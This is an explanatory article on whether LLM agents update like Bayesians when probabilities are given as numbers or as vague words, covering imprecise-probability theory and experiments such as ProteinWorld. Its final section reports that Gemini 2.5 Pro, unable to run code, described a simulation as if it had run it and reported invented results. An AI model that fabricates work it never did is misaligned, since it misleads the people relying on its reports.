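# Do LLM agents update like Bayesians on private signals, and does it matter whether probabilities are given in words or in numbers?

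## Private signals, Bayes' rule and the two ways of describing a probability

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It combines how probable a claim was beforehand with how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Psychologists and economists have used the rule for decades as a benchmark for human judgement, and researchers now apply it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

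An LLM agent is a large language model that a program uses to act in a role. The program sends the model a prompt describing a situation and a task, and treats the reply as an action, such as a vote or a bet. When several agents work on one problem, each may have a piece of evidence that the others lack, called its private signal. It is an open question whether such agents update their beliefs as much as Bayes' rule requires, and whether the answer changes when the prompt gives the probabilities in words ("likely", "well above half") instead of numbers.

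### One recruiter, one candidate

A recruiter wants to know whether a candidate is qualified. This unknown fact is the state. Before meeting the candidate, the recruiter puts the chance that they are qualified at 50%, which is the prior. The meeting leaves a good or bad impression, which is the signal. Qualified candidates make a good impression 80% of the time and unqualified ones 60% of the time. These two figures are the likelihoods of a good impression. They come from *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025), in which 40 LLM agents voted on whether to hire.

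Suppose the recruiter meets 1,000 such candidates. About 500 are qualified, and 400 of those make a good impression. Of the 500 unqualified ones, 300 do. That makes 700 good impressions, 400 of them from qualified people, so a candidate who has made a good impression is qualified with probability 400/700, or 57%. This is the posterior, the probability of the state once the signal has been taken into account. Bayes' rule is the same count in symbols, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

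P(qualified | good) = P(good | qualified) × P(qualified) / P(good)

= (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57

For a bad impression the likelihoods are the remainders, 20% and 40%:

P(qualified | bad) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33

We can check the arithmetic by averaging the two posteriors, which should give the prior of 0.5. Good impressions occur 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, so the average is 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.5. A Bayesian cannot expect the meeting, on average, to make them more favourable to the candidate.

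The rule has a second form that is often easier to use. Odds are the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. In these terms,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the likelihood of the signal if the candidate is qualified divided by its likelihood if not. A good impression has a ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, which turns even odds into 4 to 3, and 4 out of 7 is again 57%. A bad impression has a ratio of 0.2/0.4, or 1/2, which gives odds of 1 to 2 and a posterior of 33%. The odds form separates the strength of the signal from the starting point, and it brings out something the percentages half conceal: the bad impression is much the stronger piece of evidence. It halves the odds, while a good impression raises them by only a third.

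The lopsidedness arises because the signal is biased. A good impression is more common than a bad one whether or not the candidate is qualified, so it is weak evidence that the candidate is qualified. Han and colleagues also ran an unbiased version, in which qualified candidates make a good impression 80% of the time and unqualified ones 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and a good impression raises the probability that the candidate is qualified from 50% to 80%.

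The biased version is a better test of an agent than the unbiased one. In the unbiased version, the correct posterior is 80%, a number already in the prompt, so an agent can answer correctly just by repeating it. Repeating 80% in the biased version gives the wrong answer, because the correct posterior there is 57%.

In the voting experiment, an LLM agent's impression of the candidate was a sentence in its prompt. The prompt set out the vacancy, the prior and the likelihoods, then added a line such as "You got a BAD impression after meeting the candidate." The signal was private because the agents ran separately and the line appeared in only one agent's prompt. This gives the experimenter control that is hard to get with people, since the prompt fixes everything the agent has learned about this particular candidate. One agent that received the bad impression and the biased figures ran on DeepSeek-R1,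 a reasoning model from early 2025 that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The agent put the candidate's chance of being qualified at 33.3% and voted no.

### The same recruiter without the numbers

A precise description gives the prior and the likelihoods as numbers. To make a vague description, Han and colleagues had a DeepSeek-R1 chatbot put the numbers into words. The 50% prior became "a balanced chance", the 80% likelihood became "a high probability well above half", and the 60% likelihood became "distinctly lower than the qualified scenario but remaining above the halfway mark".

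A careful reader can still infer from this wording that both likelihoods are above one half and that the one for qualified candidates is larger. Because of that order, a good impression must raise the probability and a bad one must lower it. But the wording doesn't give the sizes of the likelihoods, so the reader can't work out how far the belief should move. All the readings below fit the wording if "balanced" means exactly 50%.

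| Reading of the two phrases | Posterior after a good impression | Posterior after a bad impression |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 65% | 54% | 42% |
| 80% and 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 90% and 55% | 62% | 18% |

The loss is greater after a bad impression than after a good one. Both likelihoods of a good impression lie between one half and one, so their ratio is below 2 and the posterior after a good impression must lie between 50% and 67%. After a bad impression, the posterior can lie anywhere from just above zero to just below 50%, because it depends on the chances of a bad impression, which can be very small. If the figure for someone unqualified stays at 60% and "well above half" means 95% instead of 90%, the chance that someone qualified makes a bad impression halves from 10% to 5%. The posterior then falls from 20% to 11% after a bad impression, but rises only from 60% to 61% after a good one.

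Agents still give definite figures in response to such prompts. In another vague prompt from the same experiment, a qualified candidate would "almost certainly" make a favourable impression, while an unqualified one doing so would be "a rare occurrence". A DeepSeek-R1 agent that received a favourable impression put the probability that the candidate was qualified at 91%. With a 50% prior, Bayes' rule gives 91% if the likelihood ratio is about 10, 83% if it is 5 and 97% if it is 30. The wording doesn't favour any of these ratios over the others, so 91% is a sensible answer but can't be marked right or wrong to the nearest percentage point.

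### Three standards for scoring a model

The studies judge a model's answer by three different standards. The choice of standard matters a great deal, because a model can meet one while failing another.

When the prompt contains every number, Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior, and the researcher can measure how far the model's answer is from it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, call closeness to the exact answer "posterior fidelity". They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each state's exact probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the exact probability to the stated one, and sums the results. It is zero for a perfect answer. If the recruiter's exact posterior is 57% and a model states 80%, the divergence is 0.13 in natural logarithms. If the model states 100%, the divergence would be infinite, because the model has ruled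 out a state that has a 43% chance of being true. Filbry and colleagues therefore raise stated probabilities to at least one in a million, which makes the divergence about 5.2. They chose this direction of the divergence because they consider it worse in scientific work to discard a plausible hypothesis early than to be slow to drop a refuted one.

Whether the model updated correctly is separate from whether it was right about the candidate. A recruiter who becomes certain after every good impression will be right four times in seven, and in those cases will look better than the Bayesian who said 57%. The overconfidence shows up as a mistake only over many cases.

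**The model's own prior and likelihoods.** This standard needs no outside answer. The researcher obtains three things from the model, namely its prior, its likelihoods and its posterior, and looks at whether they fit together. In logarithms Bayes' rule becomes a sum, so the test is simple to state:

log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used this equation to define a score called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. They calculated each side of the equation from the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text, then correlated the two sides across thousands of cases. In one case, the unknown is whether a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer "social observers". They computed each quantity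 in a separate instance of the model so that one answer could not affect the next.

However, a correlation doesn't measure how far beliefs move. A model whose log odds always moved exactly half as far as its own likelihoods imply would still score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues also report the slope between the two sides, which does measure this and is also 1 for a Bayesian. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to beliefs that a model states in words and to beliefs that a simple statistical probe reads from its internal activity.

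**Belief and choice.** An agent may state a probability that has no bearing on what it does. To test this, a researcher needs to know which choice each probability implies. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) makes this possible by stating the stakes in the prompt. Suppose a bet gains r points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not. With probability p, the expected gain is p × r − (1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 1/(r + 1). The agent should therefore accept above 33.3% when r = 2 and above 20% when r = 4. For the recruiter, if a good hire gains as much as a bad hire loses, the threshold is 50%, so the recruiter should hire after a good impression and decline after a bad one. If a bad hire loses twice as much as a good one gains, the threshold rises to 67% and the recruiter should decline both times. Refusing a candidate at 57% can therefore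 be consistent with the stated probability, depending on the stakes.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, make no assumption about the stakes. They ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, and test two conditions. First, the decision should carry no information about the state beyond what the stated probability contains. If, among candidates given a 57% probability, those the agent hires are qualified more often than those it turns away, its choices draw on something that its stated belief leaves out. Second, the agent should be more likely to hire as the stated probability rises. Both conditions are necessary, because an agent that states random numbers and decides at random meets the first.

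Choices alone give only a rough measure of how much an agent has updated. If the threshold for hiring is 50%, a recruiter who puts the probability at 57% and one who puts it at 80% both hire, so their votes don't show which of them read the biased signal correctly and which grossly overreacted to it. That is a good reason to use elicited beliefs, the probabilities that a model states on request, despite the doubts about what they mean. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision maker can hold inaccurate beliefs in good faith. For example, an agent that says 80% when the correct probability is 57% may still act consistently with what it said.

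When probabilities are described vaguely in words, there is no exact posterior to compare with, only a direction and perhaps a range. The other two standards still apply. If a model reads the recruiter's two phrases as 85% and 55%, those figures imply 61% after a good impression. A reply of 75% is then inconsistent with the model's own reading, regardless of what the phrases actually meant.

### Measuring the kind of error

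Knowing that a model is 10 points off does not tell anyone why. The usual tool for separating the causes goes back to Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, an economist's test of the psychologists' claim that people ignore prior information. It takes the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule and puts a weight on each part:

log posterior odds = c × log prior odds + d × log likelihood ratio

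An agent follows Bayes' rule when c and d both equal 1. If c is below 1, the agent gives the prior less weight than the rule requires, which is base-rate neglect. If d is below 1, it gives the new evidence too little weight, which is conservatism. (The letters vary between papers. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) uses d for the prior and c for the signal.) Both weights can be estimated by linear regression, given enough problems with different priors and likelihoods, and researchers have done this for people many times.

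When an unbiased recruiter with a 50% prior gets a good impression, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the correct posterior is 80%. A conservative agent with d = 0.5 behaves as if the ratio were 2, the square root of 4, and arrives at 67%. Conservatism is much harder to see with the biased signal, where a good impression would take the same agent to 54% instead of the correct 57%.

Base-rate neglect cannot appear in this example because the log prior odds are zero at a prior of 50%, so their weight c has no effect. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* explains that many experiments start from equal priors for this reason, since that leaves one weight to estimate instead of two. However, a hiring experiment with equal priors cannot show how agents treat base rates.

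Suppose only 15% of applicants are qualified and the signal is still unbiased. These numbers come from a medical example in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024), where a disease affects 15% of people and a test for it is 80% accurate. The prior odds are 15 to 85, or 0.18. Multiplying them by 4 gives 0.71, a probability of 41%. An agent with c = 0 ignores the 15% and answers 80%. With c = 0.5 it answers 63%. Kong and colleagues mention 70% as what a slightly better-informed guesser might say, which corresponds to a c of about 0.3.

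Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, associate base-rate neglect with updating too much and conservatism with updating too little. Base-rate neglect does cause too much updating when the signal goes against the prior, as it does here, but it causes too little when the two agree. For example, if 85% of applicants are qualified and one of them makes a good impression, the correct posterior is 96%. An agent that ignores the prior says 80%, so its estimate falls below the initial 85% even though the signal was favorable.

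The two faults can also cancel out. In the 15% case, an agent with c = 0.5 and d = 0.37 gives the correct answer, 41%, although it underweights both the prior and the signal. One right answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows Bayes' rule, and so are many right answers to problems that all share the same prior and likelihood ratio.

Vague descriptions make it harder to judge whether an agent updates correctly, because the formula needs a likelihood ratio and the prompt no longer gives one. Suppose an agent answers 54% after a good impression in the worded version of the recruiter's problem. It may have read the two phrases as 80% and 60% and given the signal about half its proper weight, or it may have read them as 70% and 60% and updated perfectly. To distinguish these cases, we have to ask the agent separately how it understood the words.

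## What theory recommends when a probability is vague

To judge an agent's answer to a prompt that gives probabilities in words, we need some view of what an ideal agent would do with those words. Statisticians, economists and philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed, and they still disagree. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people use "vague" to mean several different things.

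The word "likely" has a fuzzy boundary. A 75% chance is likely and a 30% chance isn't, but no exact percentage marks where "likely" begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes this fuzziness from a lack of detail. Saying that a coin's bias is "about 2/3" is vague but specific, while saying that it is "between 2/3 and 1" sets sharp limits but leaves the value open. The hiring prompt mixes the two when it places one likelihood "distinctly lower" than another, which is a fuzzy limit, but above the halfway mark, which is a sharp one.

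A reader may also be unsure which exact number the speaker had in mind. The recruiter is in this position, since the chatbot that Han and colleagues used put 80% and 60% into words. Each phrase had a correct number that the recruiter couldn't see, so the recruiter faces ordinary uncertainty about a fact.

In a case of ambiguity, nobody supplies a single probability. The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities fits both. The theories below disagree mainly about whether these people are making a mistake.

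### When a plug-in value is correct

Suppose the recruiter knows that qualified candidates make a good impression 80% of the time. For unqualified ones the recruiter has only a phrase, which could mean 50% or 70% with equal probability. Of 500 unqualified candidates, 250 would make a good impression if the phrase means 50%, and 350 if it means 70%. The recruiter should expect 300, which is what an exact figure of 60% would give:

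P(good | unqualified) = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.6

The posterior after a good impression is therefore 57%, as it was when the prompt contained the number. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, prove the general result. A learner who sees a signal without knowing which of several sources produced it is in the same position as a learner with one source that has the average likelihoods. Liang (2025), in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, gives the same rule as standard theory: treat a source that may be good or poor as one of medium accuracy. (People react less than that in experiments.)

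An uncertain prior works the same way. If "a balanced chance" is equally likely to mean 40% or 60%, the recruiter can use 50%. Chan and colleagues note that this seems counterintuitive, because it means a Bayesian's confidence in the prior has no effect on the average posterior. Using the average prior also works for any number of signals about one candidate, as long as the signals depend only on whether that candidate is qualified.

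The agent has to plug in the mean, though, and the mean can be far from the most natural reading. Suppose an agent takes "almost certainly" to mean 99%, but sees a 10% chance that the writer was speaking loosely and meant 80%. The mean is 97.1%. As with the recruiter's earlier phrases, the gap matters mostly after a bad impression. A qualified candidate makes one with probability 2.9% using the mean and 1% using the natural reading. If unqualified candidates make a bad impression 40% of the time and the prior is even, the posterior after a bad impression is 7% with the mean and 2% with the natural reading, so an agent that uses the most likely number will overreact to the bad impression.

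The uncertainty about the likelihoods must also be independent of the state. For example, 50% and 70% might be the rates at which unqualified candidates make a good impression on a strict and a lenient interviewer, while qualified candidates do equally well with both. If unqualified candidates choose the lenient interviewer three times out of four, their average rate is 65%, and the posterior after a good impression falls to 55%.

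### Several signals with the same unknown reliability

The mean is not enough when several signals share one unknown likelihood. Suppose the recruiter sees five impressions of the same candidate, all good, and that the impressions are independent once the state and the meaning of the phrase are fixed. The probability of five good impressions is 0.8⁵, or 0.328, for a qualified candidate. An agent that plugs in 60% for unqualified candidates gets 0.6⁵, or 0.078, and so a posterior of 81% that the candidate is qualified.

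But the phrase means either 50% or 70%, not 60%. An unqualified candidate makes five good impressions in a row with probability 0.031 under the 50% reading and 0.168 under the 70% reading. The average is 0.100, which gives a posterior of 0.328/(0.328 + 0.100), or 77%. The plug-in agent averaged the two readings and then took the fifth power, when it should have taken the fifth power of each and then averaged. The order matters because a long run of good impressions from an unqualified candidate happens mostly under the 70% reading, which the agent discarded by averaging first.

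The correct calculation also works one impression at a time. If the candidate is unqualified, each good impression makes the 70% reading more probable. By the fifth, the probability that an unqualified candidate makes another good impression has risen from 60% to 66%, so the likelihood ratio has dropped from 1.33 to 1.21. The plug-in agent keeps using 1.33 for every good impression. After 20 of them, it puts the odds at 315 to 1, while the correct odds are 29 to 1.

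The direction of the error depends on the signals:

| Five impressions | Plugging in 60% | Averaging over 50% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Five good | 81% | 77% |
| Three good, two bad | 37% | 40% |
| Five bad | 3.0% | 1.9% |

The plug-in agent leans too far towards "qualified" when the impressions all agree and too far towards "unqualified" when they split three to two, so its error is not simply overconfidence.

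If each impression comes from a different interviewer, drawn independently and equally likely to be strict or lenient, the mean remains correct for any number of signals, so the right answer is 81%. Immorlica and colleagues study that case. A phrase in a prompt, however, has one intended value for all the impressions it describes, so an agent that pools several of them should arrive at 77%.

Even unlimited evidence from one shared source may not bring people to agree. Standard results imply that people's beliefs eventually merge when they know how signals depend on the state. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that very small uncertainty about the signal distributions can cause lasting disagreement. Suppose the rate of good impressions could be anywhere from 60% to 80% for a qualified candidate and from 50% to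 70% for an unqualified one. After thousands of impressions, 65% of them good, a recruiter knows the rate almost exactly, but either kind of candidate could have that rate. The posterior then depends on how probable the recruiter initially thought 65% was for each kind, and two recruiters who differed on that will continue to disagree.

### Keeping a range

All these calculations need a probability for each reading of the phrase, and a prompt doesn't provide one. A rival approach, imprecise probability, avoids inventing one by representing belief as a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one exact opinion that fits the evidence. When a signal arrives, each member applies Bayes' rule separately, and their new opinions form the posterior set.

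Suppose the recruiter's two phrases mean that the probability of a good impression is 70% to 90% for qualified candidates and 50% to 70% for unqualified ones, and that the prior is even. In the least favourable case, both probabilities are 70%, so a good impression is uninformative and the posterior stays at 50%. In the most favourable case, they are 90% and 50%, and the posterior is 0.9/1.4, or 64%. The posterior therefore ranges from 50% to 64% after a good impression, and from 17% to 50% after a bad one.

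An agent with a range of probabilities needs a rule for choosing between actions. The usual economic model is maxmin expected utility, in which the agent judges each action by its lowest expected utility across the range. This explains the Ellsberg bets, because the worst case for blue is an urn with no blue marbles. It can also make the recruiter more cautious. If a good hire gains 1 and a bad hire loses 1.2, hiring has a positive expected value when the probability of a good hire exceeds 54.5%. A Bayesian recruiter at 57% therefore hires, while a maxmin recruiter whose range starts at 50% declines because the expected loss at that end is 0.1.

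### Which members of the set to keep

The calculation above kept every reading of the vague probability after the signal arrived. Economists call this full Bayesian updating, and its critics think it wastes information. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2021) imagines an investor, Kate, who consults three experts about the economy and then sees a rise in unemployment that rules out growth. The experts had put the chance of no growth at 42%, 83% and 92%. Under full Bayesian updating, Kate still takes all three equally seriously, even though the expert who said 42% had thought growth more likely.

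The opposite extreme is maximum-likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the readings that gave the observed signal the highest probability. Kate would then listen only to the 92% expert and ignore the 83% expert, whose forecast was nearly as good. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) places both rules in a family it calls classical, in which the agent selects some subset of the original set and applies Bayes' rule to each member.

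Kovach's partial Bayesian updating lies between them. The agent keeps every reading that gave the signal at least a fraction ρ of the highest probability that any reading gave it. Setting ρ to 0 keeps everything, and setting it to 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, has a different compromise, which shrinks the whole set towards the maximum-likelihood readings by a proportion α. For the recruiter's ranges the rules give these posteriors:

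| Rule | After a good impression | After a bad impression |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with means of 80% and 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Full Bayesian updating | 50% to 64% | 17% to 50% |
| Partial Bayesian updating, ρ = 0.9 | 51% to 63% | 31% to 42% |
| Cheng's rule, α = 0.5 | 53% to 60% | 29% to 43% |
| Maximum-likelihood updating | 56% | 38% |

Maximum-likelihood updating gives a single number here, but the agent reads the same phrases differently depending on the impression it receives. After a good impression it reads them as 90% and 70%, the values that make good impressions most common, and after a bad one as 70% and 50%. Discarding readings can also make the order of evidence matter, because an early signal may rule out a reading that a later one would have supported. Kovach shows that full Bayesian updating is the only member of the partial family that is guaranteed to avoid this.

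The choice of updating rule can reverse a practical conclusion. Cheng examines a published scheme in which a sender does better with deliberately ambiguous signals than with the best precise ones. The scheme works if the receiver keeps every prior, but it becomes worse for the sender than precise signalling if the receiver moves even slightly towards maximum likelihood. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, conclude that no automatic procedure can choose the rule, so whoever uses the model has to judge which one is appropriate. This makes it harder to design a marking scheme for agents.

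### Dilation

Full Bayesian updating can also make an opinion less definite whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect called dilation in the literature on imprecise probability. Suppose the two phrases are loose enough to overlap, so that the probability of a good impression is 60% to 80% for qualified candidates and 50% to 70% for unqualified ones. If the recruiter starts at exactly 50%, the posterior runs from 46% to 62% after a good impression and from 29% to 57% after a bad one. The recruiter therefore knows before the meeting that the opinion will become less definite.

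Gong and Meng give an extreme case. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a trial in which one of them, chosen at random, gets treatment I and the other gets treatment II. By symmetry, the chance that Oreta improves more is one half. Once the assignment is known, her chance depends on which treatment is better, and nobody has any information about that. Her chance could then be anywhere from 0 to 100%, whichever treatment she gets.

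The philosopher Roger White regards such cases as evidence against the whole approach. He argues that if the recruiter's belief will be the same wide range after either signal, it should be that range already. Defenders answer that the two ranges only look alike, because individual committee members hold different probabilities in each. In the trial, a member who thinks treatment I is better raises Oreta's chance if she receives it and lowers her chance if she does not, while a member who thinks it is worse does the reverse. Each member's expected posterior equals that member's prior, as it should. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not peculiar to sets of probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider whether a different updating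 rule, or a limit on which sets count as reasonable, would remove the problem.

These replies explain dilation, but it can still harm an agent that has to act on the worst case. *When Ignorance is Bliss* gives an example in which an agent knows the probability of an outcome and then observes something with an unknown connection to it. Suppose 95% of applicants are qualified. An agent that always guesses "qualified" is right 95% of the time. If it instead updates the full set on the observation, its range of probabilities for "qualified" becomes 0 to 100%, so it guesses at random under the worst-case rule and is right half the time.

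The approach has a related problem with priors. If the prompt doesn't give a base rate and the agent lets the prior range from 0 to 100%, the posterior covers the same range after any amount of inconclusive evidence, because priors of 0 and 100% never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley accepted it as a consequence of claiming total ignorance, but pointed out that priors that rule out almost nothing can still give useful results. For example, with a prior of 1% to 99%, five good impressions with a known likelihood ratio of 4 narrow the range to between 91% and almost 100%.

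### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can grant that the reader doesn't know what the words mean and still deny that the reader needs a range to make a choice, because expected gain is linear in probability. In the recruiter example, the phrase has two equally probable readings, 50% and 70%, and a bad hire costs 1.2. After a good impression, hiring is worth 0.15 if the phrase means 50% and −0.03 if it means 70%. The good impression also makes the 70% reading slightly more probable, at 54% to 46%. Weighted by these probabilities, hiring is worth 0.06. This equals its value at the single averaged posterior of 57%, so once the posteriors are averaged, the spread between the readings has no further effect on the choice.

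The vagueness matters again when the recruiter can learn more. A Bayesian has to remember the separate readings of the phrase to update correctly on a second impression, or to decide whether to ask what the phrase meant. One number is therefore enough only for the choice at hand.

The remaining objection is that the prompt doesn't settle how much weight each reading should get. Someone who gave the 50% reading a probability of 90% would use a mean of 52% and reach a posterior of 61% instead of 57%. The philosopher Mark Kaplan complains that a person with such definite probabilities is "not giving evidence its due". His complaint is strongest for Ellsberg's urn and weaker for the hiring prompts, where each phrase stood for an exact number and readers can draw on experience of how writers use such words.

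### What would count as an error

Whether a guess counts as an error therefore depends on the theory. Suppose an agent reads the phrases as 80% and 60%, and answers 57% after a good impression and 33% after a bad one. For a single signal, these answers are correct by Bayesian standards if 80% and 60% are the means of what the agent thinks the phrases could mean. The agent would be wrong to use the most natural reading of a phrase if the mean is different, or to treat 80% and 60% as exact over five good impressions and answer 81%.

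Someone who favours sets of probabilities would accept that both answers fall within the permitted ranges but object to their precision, because the words didn't give the agent enough information for an exact figure. An answer of 75% after a good impression would be a clearer error, since no reading in the stated ranges supports it. Under maximum-likelihood updating a definite answer is fine, but the agent should have said 56% and 38%. To reach both figures, it would have to interpret the phrases differently for each signal, which a Bayesian would count as incoherent.

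Even if an agent reported its whole range of posteriors, we might not be able to tell how it had interpreted the words. *Updating Under Imprecise Information* (Lin and Payró, 2024) gives two different sets of likelihoods that produce the same posterior ranges, 62.5% to 87.5% after one signal and 12.5% to 37.5% after the other.

If a message comes with no likelihoods and no set of possible ones, there may be no single correct answer to mark an agent against. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, study recommendations such as "more likely over 21" from a process that the recipient doesn't understand. They note that no unique Bayesian answer exists without further assumptions about how the recipient perceives the signal. One of the non-Bayesian rules they test treats the message as a constraint, here that the probability of being over 21 is at least 50%.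 The recipient moves part of the way to the nearest belief that satisfies the constraint. Someone at 30% who moves halfway ends at 40%, and someone already at 70% doesn't move. A Bayesian at 70% who thought the recommendation at all informative would move up.

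## Experiments in which every probability is given as a number

When a prompt states the prior and every likelihood as a number, the disputes about vague words no longer matter. In 2026, Filbry and colleagues compared the answers of several generations of models with the exact posteriors. Models without a reasoning mode updated badly, but several models with one came very close to the exact posteriors.

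### Identifying an invented protein

Filbry and colleagues' main task, ProteinWorld, is a guessing game about fictional proteins. Each world has eight proteins with eight hidden attributes, and the prompt gives the prior probability of each protein and the distribution of each attribute. The model chooses one of six experiments, sees the result and states a probability for every protein. It does this six times. They generated five worlds and made each protein the correct answer once, which gave 40 runs. They drew the parameters at random and had a language model make up the names, so no model could have memorised the answers.

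In the simple version, every attribute follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and an experiment reveals one attribute exactly. The likelihood of a result under a given protein is the height of that protein's curve at the observed value. In a smaller example with four proteins and equal priors, an experiment returned −1.47. At that value, the curve for the protein Xylocorein has a height of 0.354, the curve for Nebulase has a height of 0.012, and the other two are practically at zero. The likelihood ratio of Xylocorein to Nebulase is about 29, so the exact posterior is 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase.

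Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 64.3% and 35.7% with its reasoning mode off. It put the proteins in the right order and ruled out the right two, but its odds were 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. In Grether's formula that corresponds to a weight on the evidence of about 0.17, which is severe conservatism. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of this answer is

0.967 × ln(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033/0.357) = 0.395 − 0.079 = 0.316

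Across the 40 runs, all five models tested without reasoning had large average divergences after only a few experiments. The stronger models often named the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, so the conservatism in the example is not general. The weaker models did no better than guessing.

To measure the effect of these errors, Filbry and colleagues also ran an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. By the end of a run, the probability it gave the correct protein was, on average, at least 30 percentage points higher than that given by any model without reasoning. Some of this gap comes from the models choosing worse experiments, because a model with a wrong posterior also misjudges which experiment would be most informative. The divergence score doesn't include the effect of these choices, since it compares the model with a Bayesian that saw the same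 results.

The same models also played Twenty Questions, identifying an animal from yes-or-no answers. Nobody knows the exact likelihood of every answer for every animal, so the models were judged against their own likelihoods. Filbry and colleagues asked how probable each answer was for an animal such as a platypus, and separately how well the platypus fitted all the answers together. If a model gives each of five answers a probability of 90%, the platypus should score 0.9⁵, or 59%, before any rescaling to make the candidates add up to 100%. Without reasoning, the models' scores soon diverged from what their own likelihoods implied. The models again finished at least 30 points behind the ideal Bayesian, and by the end the weaker ones identified almost no animals correctly.

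### What reasoning mode changes

Three of the five models have a reasoning mode. With reasoning on, their divergence in the simple ProteinWorld stayed close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian. In the four-protein example, it gave exactly 96.7% and 3.3%. It copied the means and variances from the prompt, wrote out the formula for the normal curve, evaluated it for each protein and divided by the total. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and cases where the model reached its output limit before the final step. The models also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers, which would add a lot of computation for an agent that has to update after every message.

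Reasoning also helped all three models in Twenty Questions, though less completely. Gemma-4-31B kept its judgements mostly consistent for up to ten questions. BED-LLM, a framework from about a year earlier, asks the model about only one animal and one question at a time and combines the answers outside the model. Filbry and colleagues compared it with a single prompt that left the whole procedure to the model. With reasoning on, the model was consistent enough for the single prompt to do about as well as BED-LLM.

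*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gain in a wider range of models, including GPT-5. Each player gets four buttons that show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times and then names the biased one. Before any press, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the first press shows red, that button's probability rises to 37.5%, and if it shows green, the probability falls to about 6%. Green is the stronger evidence, for the same reason that the recruiter learned more from a bad impression than from a good one.

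Players can lose this game by pressing the wrong buttons or by misreading the results, and Guiomar and colleagues separate these two causes. They calculate how often the best final choice would have succeeded given the results a player collected, and count the player's shortfall from that rate as a loss from poor inference. In the eight models they ran both with and without extended reasoning, extended reasoning cut this loss by 10.9 percentage points on average. After 15 presses, the button that GPT-5 named had an average posterior probability of 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it.

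The models also gained more from extra evidence when they could reason before answering. With extended reasoning, their success rate was 40 points higher in games with 15 presses than in games with two. Models that had to answer with a single token gained only about 3 points.

### When the calculation needs a computer

The hard version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior. The attributes depend on one another through squares and other nonlinear functions, and each experiment gives a noisy reading of several attributes at once. The likelihood is an integral that nobody can solve by hand, so Filbry and colleagues estimated the correct posterior by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random values and averaging the results. They gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, first with reasoning alone and then with the ability to run Python.

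Gemini set the problem up correctly in both cases and identified the need for a simulation. Without Python it could not run one, but it described the sampling as if it had and reported the supposed results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it used the attributes' average values instead. The table shows its answers in an example with four proteins and two experiments. The last row gives the divergence score for each column.

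| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| Divergence | 0 | 1.07 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

The answer based on an invented simulation gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. The honest approximation ranked the right protein first, but it scores worse because it gave zero to two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. If only the top guess counted, the approximation would score better.

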